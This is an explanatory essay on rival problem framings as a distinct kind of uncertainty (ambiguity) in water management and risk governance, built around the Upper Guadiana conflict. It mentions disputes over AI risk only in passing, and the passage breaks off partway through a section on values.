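# Rival problem framings as a kind of uncertainty, and what they explain about disputes over AI risk

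## What is a frame, and how can a problem have more than one?

A frame is a way of understanding a situation that determines what the problem is, where its boundaries lie, who is involved and what would count as a solution. Two people can frame the same situation differently. *Uncertainty of a third kind*, a set of lecture slides by Dewulf (2012), takes an example from a conflict over the Guadiana river in Spain, where farmers in a dry basin irrigate from wells. One person sees an insufficient supply of water: agriculture needs it, the farmers have a right to pump it, and a transfer to another province makes matters worse. Another person sees excessive consumption, with farming damaging a valuable wetland and some of the farmers pumping illegally.

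The two people will want different things from research. The first will ask how much rain falls, how much the reservoirs hold and how much water the transfer takes away. The second will ask how many wells have a permit, which crops use the most water and how far the water table can drop before the wetland dries out. The first wants to bring more water to the farms, while the second wants the farms to take less. More data may not bring them together, because each can accept all of the other's figures and still think them irrelevant.

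In arguments about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), some people see the problem as the harms that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination and surveillance, while others see it as the possible extinction of humanity. If the two camps disagree only about the facts, evidence could in principle settle the dispute, but evidence alone may not be enough if they have different frames.

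The two people in the river basin can define the problem differently even if they agree about the shortfall. Both may accept that people use more water each year than the basin receives, and that underground reserves make up the difference. The first person treats water use as fixed, on the grounds that the farms legitimately need that much, and looks for ways to increase the supply. The second treats the supply as fixed, because it is what the basin can give, and looks for ways to reduce use. Dewulf describes a problem as a gap between the current situation and a desired one, and adds that people construct this gap, as these two do in different ways from the same shortfall.

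Framing is the process of giving a situation meaning, often in exchange with others. Dewulf divides it into selecting, focusing and embedding. Selecting means drawing a boundary around the issue, for instance by including or excluding a wetland. Focusing means putting one element in the foreground. Both sides of a dispute may know about illegal wells, but only one side starts with them. Embedding means treating one element as containing the others. A farmer may think of water as one input to a farm business, while an ecologist thinks of the farm as one user of a river system.

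Selecting is the easiest of these to observe. Dewulf and Bouwen (2008), in *Frames, scales and actors*, studied a river project in southern Ecuador, where sediment in the water caused problems for a hydroelectric plant but provided a living for people who mined sand. In interviews about one small catchment, 18 organisations and groups raised a total of ten issues. Deforestation came up most often, but only 12 of the 18 mentioned it, and none mentioned more than six issues. These counts show what people brought up when asked, which is not quite the same as what they would have thought relevant if the interviewer had suggested it.

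### One correct description, or several sound ones

The word "framing" is probably better known from psychology, where it has a different connotation. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) used "decision frame" to mean a person's conception of the options, the possible outcomes and the conditions that connect them. They asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. Programme A would save 200 people for certain. Programme B had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two percent of the students chose A.

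A second group of 155 students read the same story with the outcomes worded as deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die. Programme D had one chance in three that nobody would die and two chances in three that 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C, the certain outcome. But C is the same programme as A, because saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, and D is the same as B.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, their theory of choice under risk. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss matters a little less than the one before. Let v be the subjective value of an outcome, ignoring the theory's separate adjustment for how people weigh probabilities. For gains, v(200) is greater than one third of v(600), so saving 200 people for certain looks better than the gamble. For losses, v(−400)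 is lower than two thirds of v(−600), so the gamble looks better than 400 certain deaths. Changing the wording from lives saved to deaths moves the reference point from "everyone dies" to "nobody dies", which reverses the preference.

Nothing about the disease has changed, so a consistent chooser should give the same answer both times. In a later paper, *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman called this requirement invariance, meaning that different descriptions of the same choice should yield the same preference. People would satisfy it if they translated every description into one standard form, a "canonical representation", before choosing, for instance by subtracting deaths from the total to get survivors. People do not do this on their own. Respondents who read statistics on two treatments for lung cancer favoured radiation over surgery more often when the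 figures gave deaths than when they gave survivors, and the effect was no smaller among experienced physicians.

Tversky and Kahneman compared frames to viewpoints in a mountain range. If which of two peaks looks taller depends on where you stand, at least one impression is wrong, because the peaks' actual heights don't change. They knew the comparison had limits. In some problems, one frame is plainly better. When 150 students made two choices about money side by side, 73 percent picked a pair of options that together gave a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Another available pair gave the same chances of winning $250 or losing $750, and everyone in a separate group preferred it when shown the combined figures. The disease problem can't be resolved this way. People who discover that their preferences are inconsistent know that one has to change, but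 it isn't obvious which.

The water dispute differs from all these experiments because its two frames can't be fully converted into each other. The students faced the same two programmes under either wording, and a reader can convert one wording into the other by arithmetic without losing information. In the river basin, arithmetic converts only the shortfall. It can't convert a farmer's right to pump into the condition of a wetland, and the two people are choosing from different lists of options. There is no evident standard way to describe the problem, so their disagreement alone doesn't show that either of them has made a mistake.

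A second research tradition starts from situations of this sort. It goes back largely to the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who studied sensemaking, or how people work out what is going on around them. *Taking meaningful decisions* (Dewulf, 2019) summarises his account in three steps. People act in a confusing world and single out parts of what they experience, settle on one interpretation of those parts over others, and keep the interpretations that served them well for the next occasion. Weick thought the difficulty in such situations is often confusion, not ignorance. In a sentence Dewulf quotes, the problem is that "there are too many meanings, not too few". More information cures ignorance, but it may not help someone who already has three ways of reading the information at hand. The policy scholars Donald Schön and Martin Rein took a related view of public controversies, tracing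 them to the frames beneath the parties' positions.

Dewulf uses the example of Lima, a desert city of ten million people that depends on water from the Andes. A decision about conserving water in the highlands can start from the highlands as a source of water for the city, as the living space of the communities there, or as a place of rare biodiversity. All three descriptions are true, so no survey could show which one is correct, but the one people start from greatly affects what they decide to do. Dewulf distinguishes this from another difficulty Lima faces, which is that crucial information about its water is missing or highly uncertain.

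A problem may have several sound descriptions, but some descriptions are still wrong. Someone who blames the shortage on a transfer to another province, when no such transfer exists, is wrong about the facts and can't defend the claim as a different frame. The two traditions don't contradict each other. Each is convincing about its own cases, and the cases differ in whether the competing descriptions can be translated into one another.

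### In the mind or in conversation

Researchers also disagree about what sort of thing a frame is. *Disentangling approaches to framing in conflict and negotiation research* (Dewulf, Gray and colleagues, 2009) reviews studies of conflict that use the term and finds two answers. On the cognitive approach, a frame is a mental representation, a structure of expectations that a person carries from one situation to the next. On the interactional approach, people produce frames together as they talk and respond to each other. Dewulf and Bouwen, who favour the interactional approach, contrast what goes on "between the ears" with what goes on "between the noses".

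The usual example of the interactional view comes from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. When two monkeys bite each other, whether it is a fight or a game depends on the signals they exchange as they do it, and neither can make it a game alone. Human meetings are somewhat similar. A sand miner may talk about sediment one way to a neighbour and another way to an engineer from the power plant, and the engineer's reply will affect what the miner says next.

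Dewulf and colleagues also distinguished three things that people frame. The first is the issue itself, such as the water shortage. The second is identities and relationships, such as whether the farmers are thieves or families trying to earn a living. The third is the interaction process, as when one side believes it has come to negotiate and the other believes it has come to hear a plan. Applying each of the two views of what a frame is to these three things gives six approaches, which the review aimed to stop researchers from confusing.

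Researchers who take frames to be mental structures can interview people one at a time and compare the results, while those who take them to be products of interaction have to watch people deal with one another, because a frame may change during a meeting. The second view also offers more hope of changing frames. If they form in conversation, then conversation can presumably alter them, whereas a fixed structure in the mind would be harder to shift. The two views are compatible up to a point, since a person needs some grasp of a situation before saying anything about it.

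### Two standard kinds of uncertainty and a proposed third

Nothing so far shows that a clash of frames is a kind of uncertainty. Analysts who advise governments had long sorted uncertainties into types, and in *Defining Uncertainty*, Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) tried to combine the competing lists for people who build models to support policy. They defined uncertainty as any departure from complete deterministic knowledge, which they considered an unachievable ideal. In their scheme, every uncertainty has a location (the part of the model where it arises), a level (where it falls between full knowledge and total ignorance) and a nature.

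The scheme allows for two natures of uncertainty. One is incomplete knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, which more research could in principle resolve. Nobody may know how much water the unregistered wells in a basin draw, for example, but inspectors could locate the wells and meter them. The other is unpredictability, or ontological uncertainty, which comes from variation in the system itself. A farmer can use a long record of rainfall to see how much wet years differ from dry ones, but not to predict how much rain will fall in a particular spring ten years from now. Research does not always reduce total uncertainty, because new knowledge about a complex process can, as Walker and colleagues point out, reveal uncertainties that nobody had noticed.

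Walker and colleagues also wrote that policymakers, scientists and other interested parties may fail to agree on a single definition of the problem, and that the analysis must then explore rival framings. Their scheme puts this disagreement under location, in a category called "context", which covers the boundaries of the system that the model represents. An analyst could therefore say where in the modelling work the Guadiana dispute arises, but would find its nature harder to classify. Neither meters on every well nor a perfect forecast of the rain would settle whether the basin has too little supply or too much consumption. The scheme also covers only uncertainty as modellers see it, and leaves aside policymakers' uncertainty about how to value the results.

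Two years later, Dewulf, Craps and colleagues (2005) proposed a third kind of uncertainty in *Integrated management of natural resources*. They observed that people who use the same river or forest depend on one another but may still disagree about what is at stake. When these people frame an issue in very different ways, the paper calls the result ambiguity, meaning that there are two or more equally plausible interpretations. Ambiguity in this sense does not mean vague language or, as in economics, a gamble with unknown odds. Dewulf later gave each of the three kinds its own scale. In his scheme, unpredictability is a feature of the world and ranges from fully deterministic to chaotic. Incomplete knowledge is a feature of a person's state of mind and ranges from perfect knowledge to total ignorance. Ambiguity is a feature of the state of society and ranges from unanimous clarity to total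 confusion.

Dewulf and colleagues concluded that if the parties have not agreed on what the problem is, an expert who solves a clearly defined problem may have solved it for only one of them. They wanted managers to give more attention to continuous negotiation, in which the parties acknowledge each other's frames and look for connections between them. Some or all of the parties would have to revise or broaden their own frames. Experts would supply relevant information and support the joint learning, without promising total predictability or defining the issues in advance.

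The proposal depends heavily on the words "equally plausible". In a later lecture, Dewulf refers instead to several "valid" ways of framing a problem. This is a weaker condition, because two frames can both be valid even if one is more convincing. Under either wording, the frames must be plausible or valid to somebody, and in 2008 Marcela Brugnach, Dewulf and colleagues rebuilt the account around the relations between people and what they are trying to know.

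## What does it mean to say that uncertainty lies between people?

In *Toward a relational concept of uncertainty* (2008), a paper for people who manage water and other natural resources, Brugnach, Dewulf, Pahl-Wostl and Taillieu proposed that uncertainty depends on how people relate to what they are trying to understand. One kind of uncertainty, on this view, arises when several people understand the same thing differently. Uncertainty is usually thought of as belonging to one person, such as a forecaster who is unsure about next month's rain or an engineer who is unsure about the strength of a dam.

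They define uncertainty as the lack of "a unique and complete understanding of the system to be managed". An understanding is incomplete when managers do not know how much water the wells in a basin draw, or cannot know how much rain will fall there. It is not unique when people understand the system differently, however much each of them knows. Dewulf and Biesbroek (2018), in *Nine lives of uncertainty in decision-making*, point out that this definition is broad enough to cover all three kinds of uncertainty.

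The older definition was narrower. Suppose two people knew everything measurable about a river basin and could predict its flow exactly. They would have the complete deterministic knowledge that Walker and colleagues took as their ideal, so by the older definition they would face no uncertainty. By the newer definition, some uncertainty would remain if one of them understood the basin as short of water and the other as overused. The case for a third kind of uncertainty therefore depends largely on the word "unique". The end of the newer definition also ties uncertainty to a system that somebody has to manage. Two hydrologists can describe a river differently for decades without much consequence, but the difference matters once a water authority has to decide what to do about the river.

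### Objects, actors and relationships

Uncertainty has three elements in this account: an object of knowledge, such as an aquifer or a fish population; one or more actors who know something about it or need to; and the relationships between the actors and the object, which Brugnach and colleagues call knowledge relationships. An aquifer holds a definite amount of water, and uncertainty arises only when someone needs to know that amount.

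The same object can therefore be uncertain for one person and not for another. A water official may have no idea how many unregistered wells there are in a district, but every farmer who dug one knows about it, and probably about the neighbours' wells too. A list of unknowns that named only the objects would record the number of wells as missing information, without showing that the information exists, scattered among people who may not want to share it. Dewulf and Biesbroek similarly observe that knowledge relevant to environmental decisions is usually spread over many parties, some of whom gain by keeping theirs hidden.

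The subtitle of the 2008 paper names the three knowledge relationships plainly as "knowing too little, knowing too differently, and accepting not to know". Accepting not to know corresponds to unpredictability. EcoShape's *Visualising and managing uncertainties*, which applies the scheme to Dutch coastal engineering, uses weather as its example. Even a rough forecast fails beyond about two weeks, because tiny differences in the starting conditions grow into large ones. Knowing too little corresponds to incomplete knowledge. EcoShape's example comes from the Sand Engine, an enormous deposit of sand on the Dutch coast. Engineers did not know how the sand would affect groundwater levels, but they could find out through further research.

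Ambiguity, or knowing too differently, lies between people in the sense that it is a difference in how they relate to the same object. It therefore normally takes at least two people, while incomplete knowledge and unpredictability need only one person and one object. Neither of the two people has to be in doubt. A farmer may be sure that a basin lacks water, while an ecologist is just as sure that farms use too much. An interviewer who asked each of them separately how certain they were would find no uncertainty, and would discover the ambiguity only by comparing their accounts of the problem.

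"Between people" describes where rival frames usually come from better than it describes where anyone feels uncertain. Dewulf notes in his lecture slides that frames can differ between points in time as well as between persons and groups, so someone might see a shortage one year and overuse the next. An official who has listened to everybody may also end up with several frames in mind and not know which to act on. One person then feels the doubt, even though it comes from differences among others. Dewulf and Biesbroek also use the singular when they summarise the 2008 idea as a relationship between "a decision maker" and a system.

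### Why ambiguity has its own scale

Dewulf and Biesbroek give three reasons for distinguishing the kinds of uncertainty: the kinds concern different phenomena, call for different responses, and require different scales for judging their severity. The scale for ambiguity runs from unanimous clarity to total confusion. It can't be merged with the scale for incomplete knowledge, because a situation can be high on one and low on the other.

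The people of a village may all agree that the falling water table is the problem, even though nobody has measured the aquifer. Two government departments, one responsible for irrigation and the other for wetlands, may have excellent data on the same aquifer and still be far from agreeing on what the problem is. A survey would help the village a good deal but might do nothing for the departments. Dewulf and Biesbroek warn that more information can even increase ambiguity, presumably because it gives people more material to interpret in different ways.

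The scale is still rather rough. It has named ends but no unit, and no rule for deciding whether five overlapping frames make a situation more ambiguous than two opposed ones. It also combines agreement with clarity, though people can have one without the other. They can agree unanimously on a vague goal such as "sustainable water use" without being clear about what it means. And two well-organised groups with firm, incompatible frames are not confused in the ordinary sense, since each knows what it thinks. The scale supports the claim that ambiguity differs from ignorance, but it would be hard to use for measurement.

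### Three relationships and three systems

Brugnach and colleagues divided what a water manager needs to know about into a natural system, a technical system and a social system. They crossed these with the three knowledge relationships to get a grid of nine cells. The Guadiana basin can provide an example for each.

In the natural system, nobody can predict the rainfall in a particular spring ten years ahead. The size of the aquifer may be unknown, but geologists could estimate it. Some people may see the aquifer as a store of water for crops, and others as what keeps a wetland alive.

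The technical system consists of wells, pumps, canals and the like. A new irrigation method may have side effects that nobody can foresee. Engineers may not know how much water an old canal leaks, but they could measure it. One person may see a canal that brings in water from elsewhere as the solution to a shortage, while another may see it as a way to put off using less water.

The social system has the same three kinds of uncertainty. An official can't predict how farmers will react to a new restriction. The official may also not know which farmers hold permits, though searching the records would help. Whether a farmer who pumps without a permit is stealing or exercising an old right depends on how people frame the act.

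In the grid, ambiguity can concern nature as well as people and politics. People can agree on an aquifer's depth to the metre and still disagree about what it is for. Uncertainty about social matters can also come from a lack of records rather than a difference of opinion, and often does. Dewulf and Biesbroek cite a 2016 review by Jensen and Wu, which found that researchers studying water policy focused on physical sources of uncertainty and neglected human behaviour, particularly in work on floods. An analyst who filled in only the natural and technical rows would make the same mistake.

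### The Upper Guadiana, one frame at a time

Brugnach and colleagues worked through an example from the Upper Guadiana, a basin covering 16,000 square kilometres of Spain's central plateau. They began with the uncertainties that a regional official would list, then added the frames of an ecologist, the government and a farmer. *Identifying Uncertainty Guidelines for Supporting Policy Making in Water Management* (van der Keur, Brugnach and colleagues, 2010), a later study of the basin, records many of the questions that were open there. These give a good idea of what each of them would be unsure about.

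If the official thinks of the problem as a shortage, the list will start with supply. Nobody can say how much rain will fall, or exactly how climate change will affect it. Nobody knows how many illegal wells there are or how much they pump. The data and models used to estimate the available water are doubtful. If the authorities are considering a water transfer, the official will also wonder how the public would react. All of these are either incomplete knowledge or unpredictability, and the remedies they suggest are familiar ones, such as improving the models, finding the wells (van der Keur and colleagues mention remote sensing), keeping a reserve for dry years, and perhaps transferring water.

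The ecologist begins with the wetlands and asks how far the water table would have to rise before they recovered. According to van der Keur and colleagues, recovery of the aquifer is necessary but not sufficient, so the ecologist has to ask what else the wetlands need. It is also hard to tell whether a rise in groundwater comes from the measures taken or from a wet year. The illegal wells, which the official saw as a gap in the estimate of supply, are still on the list, but the ecologist sees them as part of the damage. Farm water use no longer looks fixed, so pumping less and growing other crops become possible solutions.

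For the government, the problem extends beyond the basin. Parts of the Upper Guadiana are a biosphere reserve and could lose that status if the wetlands don't recover. European farm subsidies have encouraged crops that need a lot of water, and nobody knows exactly how future farm policy or world trade rules will affect what farmers plant. Dewulf's slides include unsuitable crops and weak law enforcement in the "excessive consumption" frame. In this frame, subsidies and permits are as much a part of the problem as hydrology. The government can buy private water rights, enforce its permits, or press for different subsidies.

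The farmer needs to make a living and has a claim to the water under the land. The main unknowns are probably whether the right to pump will last and what crops and subsidies will pay in a few years. A government purchase of water rights may look like the end of irrigated farming in the area, and counting wells by satellite may look like policing. Van der Keur and colleagues report that both the purchases and closer surveillance were controversial. The farmer would presumably prefer secure rights and a larger supply, or at least compensation for using less.

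Adding the frames lengthens the list of ordinary unknowns. It also adds an uncertainty that none of the four people would have listed, which is what the problem in the basin is. The possible solutions began with ways to find or move water and now include crops, subsidies, permits and property rights. Some of the original remedies are still available but are no longer neutral. The official wanted a count of the wells to improve an estimate, but the ecologist could use the same count as evidence of harm, and the government could use it as a basis for fines. A farmer might oppose the count for those reasons without disputing its accuracy.

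The four figures are simplified. A farmer with a permit whose well is running dry because of illegal pumping next door might agree with the ecologist about enforcement and with other farmers about everything else. The example shows how different frames lead to different uncertainties, but it doesn't show how many frames people in the basin actually held or how those frames were distributed among them.

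### Turning one uncertainty into another

In Brugnach and colleagues' account, uncertainty depends on a relationship between people and a problem. They conclude that people can sometimes deal with uncertainty by reframing the problem instead of removing the uncertainty, and that reframing may turn one kind of uncertainty into another.

An official who asks how much rain will fall in the spring ten years from now faces unpredictability. If the official asks instead how dry a spring the farms could survive, the problem is incomplete knowledge. Agronomists can test crops, and economists can study the farms' finances. The rain is just as unpredictable, but the decision depends on it less.

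Ambiguity can also turn into incomplete knowledge. Farmers and ecologists who disagree about what the basin is for might agree on a minimum level for the water table, for different reasons. They then need to know how much water can be pumped without going below that level, which is a question for a hydrologist. The reverse is just as possible. An inspector who seems to lack only a count of illegal wells may find that farmers dispute what is being counted. They reject the word "illegal" because they believe their right to the water is older than the permit system.

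Reframing has drawbacks that are easy to overlook in these examples. Somebody chooses the new question, and the choice can favour one side. An authority that treats the whole conflict as a lack of data can send out surveyors for years and avoid arguing about who should use less water. Owners may not want to run the kind of farm that can survive a very dry spring. Reframing leaves the uncertainty in place and only stops a particular decision from depending on it, and the people affected may not accept the decision in its new form.

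The idea is also hard to reconcile with Dewulf's division between a state of the world, a state of mind and a "state of society", which Dewulf and Biesbroek keep. If unpredictability is simply a feature of rain, it is strange to say that an official can convert it into something else by asking a different question. But the two descriptions are compatible if we separate the phenomenon from its role in a decision. How much rainfall varies is a fact about the world, while whether anyone needs to predict it depends on what they are trying to do. The 2008 account is mostly about this role in decisions, and the later labels are mostly about where each kind of uncertainty originates.

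### How ambiguity entered the standard classification

By the end of the decade, other researchers had produced many variants of the scheme that Walker and colleagues published in 2003, as they tried to repair it or adapt it to their own fields. Kwakkel, Walker and Marchau (2010) reviewed these variants in *Classifying and communicating uncertainties in model-based policy analysis* and combined them in a new framework. The framework kept the original dimensions of location, level and nature, and added ambiguity under nature, alongside the epistemic and ontological kinds.

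In the 2003 scheme, an analyst would look for rival definitions of a problem mainly under "context", when drawing the boundary of the system. Once ambiguity counts as a nature of uncertainty, it can occur at any location. Two parties might accept the same boundary and the same model of an aquifer, for instance, but understand a predicted two-metre fall in the water table differently, one as a downside of farming and the other as the loss of a wetland.

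Ambiguity fits less comfortably with the dimension of level. Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty Terminology*, explain that levels mainly concern how well people can assign likelihoods. There are five between complete certainty and absolute ignorance:

1. People recognise that they are not certain but do not measure the uncertainty.
2. They can list several possibilities and give probabilities for them.
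3. They can rank the possibilities by likelihood, without saying how much more likely one is than another.
4. They can list the possibilities but not rank them, which is known as deep uncertainty.
5. They cannot list the possibilities, and admit that they may be surprised.

A clash of frames differs from the fourth level of uncertainty, although in both cases an analyst can list the alternatives, here "too little supply" and "too much consumption", without ranking them. When analysts face deep uncertainty about the climate of 2060, one future, whether or not it is on their list, will eventually happen and rule out the others. Nothing that happens in the basin has to rule out either frame. The frames are not competing predictions, so it makes little sense to give the shortage frame a probability of 60 percent. Someone could perhaps rank them by plausibility, but the proposal of 2005 reserved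 the word "ambiguity" for interpretations that are equally plausible. The difference between frames and futures is a good reason for Dewulf's separate scale, whatever its faults.

Not everyone adopted the new place for ambiguity at once. Walker (2011), in *Policy Analysis, 1962-2012*, a farewell lecture at Delft University of Technology, still gave uncertainty only two natures. He was recounting the 2003 scheme, so the omission may not mean that he had changed his mind. In that scheme, the differing weights that policymakers and other interested parties attach to outcomes were another location of uncertainty. The lecture also quotes a definition of deep uncertainty that puts disagreement under level instead. The definition, from Walker's former colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, covers cases in which analysts do not know the right model, the probabilities or the value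 of the outcomes, or in which "the parties to a decision cannot agree" on them.

Van der Keur and colleagues classified uncertainty in yet another way, although Brugnach and Dewulf were both among them. They treated multiple frames as a source of uncertainty, alongside data, models and the boundary conditions of the water system. They recognised only two natures of uncertainty, and described ontological uncertainty as including diversity in values and beliefs. They took this classification from their own earlier study, which followed the 2003 scheme.

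Within a few years, researchers in a small field thus classified disagreement between people as a location, a level, a source and a nature of uncertainty. The choice affects how managers should respond. If diversity in beliefs is ontological, like the weather, they should accept it and prepare for its effects. If it is a separate nature of uncertainty, they have reason to try to get people with different frames talking to each other. Classifying it this way helps managers see that option, but field studies are needed to test whether it works.

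### Nine types of uncertainty

Dewulf and Biesbroek extended the account in 2018 by asking what people are uncertain about. They used three categories that the public administration scholars Joop Koppenjan and Erik-Hans Klijn had distinguished in 2004. People can be uncertain about the substance of an issue, which includes the problem itself, its causes and its possible solutions; about strategies, which are the choices other people make in the course of a decision; and about institutions, which are the formal and informal rules under which they make it.

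Koppenjan and Klijn had already noticed that uncertainty about substance can come from diverging frames as well as a lack of information. Dewulf and Biesbroek applied the three natures of uncertainty to all three objects, which produces nine types.

| What people are uncertain about | Incomplete knowledge | Unpredictability | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | How polluted is this river? | How will its flow change over the coming decades? | Does the basin have too little water or too much farming? |
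| Strategies | What do the other parties want, and whom have they talked to? | Will a partner carry out its part of a deal? | Was a neighbour's move defensive or a provocation? |
| Institutions | Which laws and unwritten rules apply here? | Will a government leave a treaty? | Does this case fall under the rule? |

The Guadiana conflict is an example of substantive ambiguity, the type that the earlier work had mainly studied. Strategic ambiguity concerns what other people are doing. Dewulf and Biesbroek contrast it with the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which each of two players must choose without knowing what the other will choose. In strategic ambiguity, people have already seen the act but disagree about what kind of act it was. One party may describe its own behaviour as an unavoidable defence while another sees aggression, or what one calls sincere cooperation another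 may see as opportunism. When a politician stops a subsidy programme, observers may call the decision firm, responsible, cowardly or untrustworthy.

Institutional ambiguity is a disagreement about what the rules are or how they apply. Some of it is unavoidable, because a rule has to be general enough to cover many situations, and people must decide whether it covers a new one. Poorly defined criteria add to the ambiguity. Institutional ambiguity differs from not knowing a rule, which a lawyer or an experienced colleague could remedy, and from being unable to predict a change of rules. Dewulf and Biesbroek's example of an unpredictable change is the United States' withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement in 2017.

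A single act can involve all three forms of ambiguity. When the Spanish government buys water rights in the Upper Guadiana, people may disagree about whether the purchase addresses the real problem, which is a question of substance. They may also disagree about what the government is doing, since what one farmer sees as an offer of compensation may look to another like an attempt to close down farming. And if they understand the water right itself differently, they may dispute what its owner can sell. Persuading the farmers that the aquifer is overused would address only the first disagreement, and they might still refuse to sell.

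Dewulf and Biesbroek see strategic and institutional ambiguity as blind spots in earlier research, and say that Brugnach and colleagues had covered only substantive uncertainty. This seems a little unfair, since the 2008 grid did have a row for the social system. But that row mostly treats people as part of what a manager has to understand, while the 2018 scheme treats them as actors who interpret the manager's actions as well as the water problem. The 2018 scheme therefore also covers disputes over an official's own conduct, and the farmer's view of the satellite shows that such disputes are realistic.

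For each of the nine types, the paper lists strategies that actors can pursue alone or together. The classification is useful mainly for choosing among these strategies, because people who misjudge the type may put their effort into the wrong remedy. Explaining the rules more fully, for instance, won't help parties who already know them well but interpret them differently. Dewulf and Biesbroek suggest that more research on the effects of nanotechnology could inflame the debate if the participants disagree about what is at stake. They also admit that the type is not always obvious. For example, scientists have a limited understanding of how much methane the Arctic Ocean emits, and it is unclear whether more research would help or the emissions are too variable to predict.

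## How can a clash of frames be told apart from a dispute about facts, values or words?

People who disagree about a risk often don't know what kind of disagreement they are having. Two officials may argue about whether a chemical plant is "safe" when one means the odds of an explosion and the other means the air its neighbours breathe. They might also have different figures, care about different people, or be trying to answer different questions. Each kind of disagreement needs its own remedy. More measurements, for example, won't help people who want different things.

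The word "ambiguity" does little to distinguish these situations, because researchers have used it for nearly all of them. Johansen and Rausand (2014), in *Ambiguity in Risk Assessment*, reviewed its meanings for engineers who assess major accidents, and remarked that having so many was itself a source of ambiguity. In the dictionary sense, people can understand an ambiguous expression, such as "bank", in two or more ways, whereas a vague word, such as "tall", has borderline cases. Brugnach and colleagues meant neither of these by "ambiguity", and other specialists mean something else again.

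### Unknown odds, disputed outcomes and too little information

In economics, the term goes back to Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 article *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, which describes two imaginary urns, each with 100 balls. The first contains red and black balls in an unknown ratio, with anywhere from 0 to 100 red. The second contains exactly 50 of each. A player picks a colour and wins $100 by drawing it. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but most would rather draw from the second urn, whichever colour they bet on.

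No set of probabilities fits these choices. Someone who would rather bet on red from the second urn seems to think red is less likely in the first, which puts its probability there below one half. By the same reasoning, the probability of black in the first urn is also below one half. But every ball in that urn is either red or black, so the two probabilities must add to 1. Ellsberg found that many thoughtful people kept to their choices after considering the conflict, including Leonard Savage, who had written the axioms of rational choice that these choices violate.

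Ellsberg's explanation was that people care about the quality of their information as well as the likelihoods they derive from it. He called this quality ambiguity, and said it depends on the amount, type, reliability and "unanimity" of the information. Including unanimity brings him fairly close to Brugnach and colleagues, and he counted widely differing expectations among individuals as a sign of high ambiguity. But his players disagree, if at all, about how likely an event is. They all know what a red ball is and why it matters, and they could settle any disagreement by emptying the urn and counting the balls. In the terms of the 2008 account, they have incomplete knowledge. His example of a new president's performance fits less neatly, since people may dispute what a good performance would be as well as how likely it is.

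Andy Stirling, who studies science policy, wrote that under ambiguity "it is not the probabilities but the possible outcomes themselves that are problematic" (quoted in Johansen and Rausand). Two people may agree, for instance, that genes from a modified crop will almost certainly reach wild plants nearby, but one regards this as serious damage and the other as nothing much. They cannot multiply the probability by the size of the harm until they agree on what the harm is. Stirling also wrote of "contradictory certainties", a phrase that fits the farmer and the ecologist in the Guadiana basin.

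Johansen and Rausand object that Stirling's contrast implies that a single objective picture could describe some risks. They think none could be described that way, because every description of a risk depends on somebody's knowledge and judgement. This is a good reason not to sort risks into ambiguous and unambiguous ones. It matters less for sorting disputes, because people may agree about what the outcomes are in some disputes and not in others, whether or not risk is objective.

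Renn and Klinke (2013), in *A Framework of Adaptive Risk Governance for Urban Planning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. Interpretative ambiguity exists when people draw different but legitimate conclusions from the same data, for example about whether an effect is adverse. Their examples include low doses of radiation and the hormone treatment of cattle. Normative ambiguity exists when people disagree about what is tolerable, perhaps because some of them get the benefits and others bear the danger. Examples include nuclear power, prenatal genetic screening and passive smoking. They rate passive smoking low on complexity and scientific uncertainty but high on ambiguity, so people may understand the effects of smoke well and still argue about what to allow.

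Interpretative ambiguity is harder to tell apart from plain ignorance than these definitions suggest. Renn and Klinke list low concentrations of gene-damaging substances under interpretative ambiguity, and the possible health effects of pollutants below the threshold of statistical significance under scientific uncertainty. A single substance could belong on both lists. If two toxicologists read the same weak signal differently, they may have different ideas of what an adverse effect is, or the signal may be too weak to interpret, in which case a larger study would help. Johansen and Rausand also find interpretative and normative ambiguity so closely related that it is hard to separate them.

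In *The Role of Uncertainty in the Policy Process*, Hemesath and Wenzelburger (2026) argue that an influential theory in political science hides the situations in which officials know almost nothing and have to act anyway. The theory is John Kingdon's multiple streams framework, which explains how issues reach a government's agenda. It assumes that policymakers work under constant ambiguity, meaning that there are many ways to think about the same circumstances and that more information would not help. Hemesath and Wenzelburger argue that this describes people with too much information. They therefore distinguish "epistemic" ambiguity, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from "interpretative" ambiguity, which comes from rival readings of the knowledge people have. They add a "persistent" kind, which comes from the unpredictability of complex systems.

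Hemesath and Wenzelburger illustrate the difference with an imaginary coastal city where the sea suddenly rises. At first nobody knows what caused the rise, whether it will last or which neighbourhoods it will affect, and officials can't be sure what to measure. When the first data arrive, perhaps pointing to one neighbourhood, a new argument begins. Some people want a sea wall, while others want to restrict building. Some question how the data were collected, or distrust the conclusions because these go against their own interests. Hemesath and Wenzelburger expect such arguments to intensify as the data become more reliable, presumably because people can then see more clearly who stands to lose.

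Only the interpretative kind is ambiguity in the sense of Brugnach and colleagues, who had already classed ignorance and unpredictability separately, so the criticism applies to a different theory. It is still a useful warning against diagnosing a clash of frames whenever people talk past each other. In the first week of the flood, the residents may talk past each other because none of them knows anything yet. The paper does not show how often real disputes follow this course, because it proposes hypotheses for later research without testing them.

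### Is ambiguity only a disagreement about values?

The grid that Brugnach and colleagues published in 2008 lists differing values under multiple frames, so "ambiguity" may just be a new name for disagreement about values. If the farmer cares about farms and the ecologist cares about wetlands, it isn't obvious what the concept of frames adds.

The idea of a clash of frames does not help explain some disputes. Suppose two city councillors are deciding whether to build a flood wall. They agree on its cost and that it would protect 200 houses and destroy a park, but one of them cares more about the park. They are answering the same question with the same list of considerations, and differ only in how much weight they give each one.

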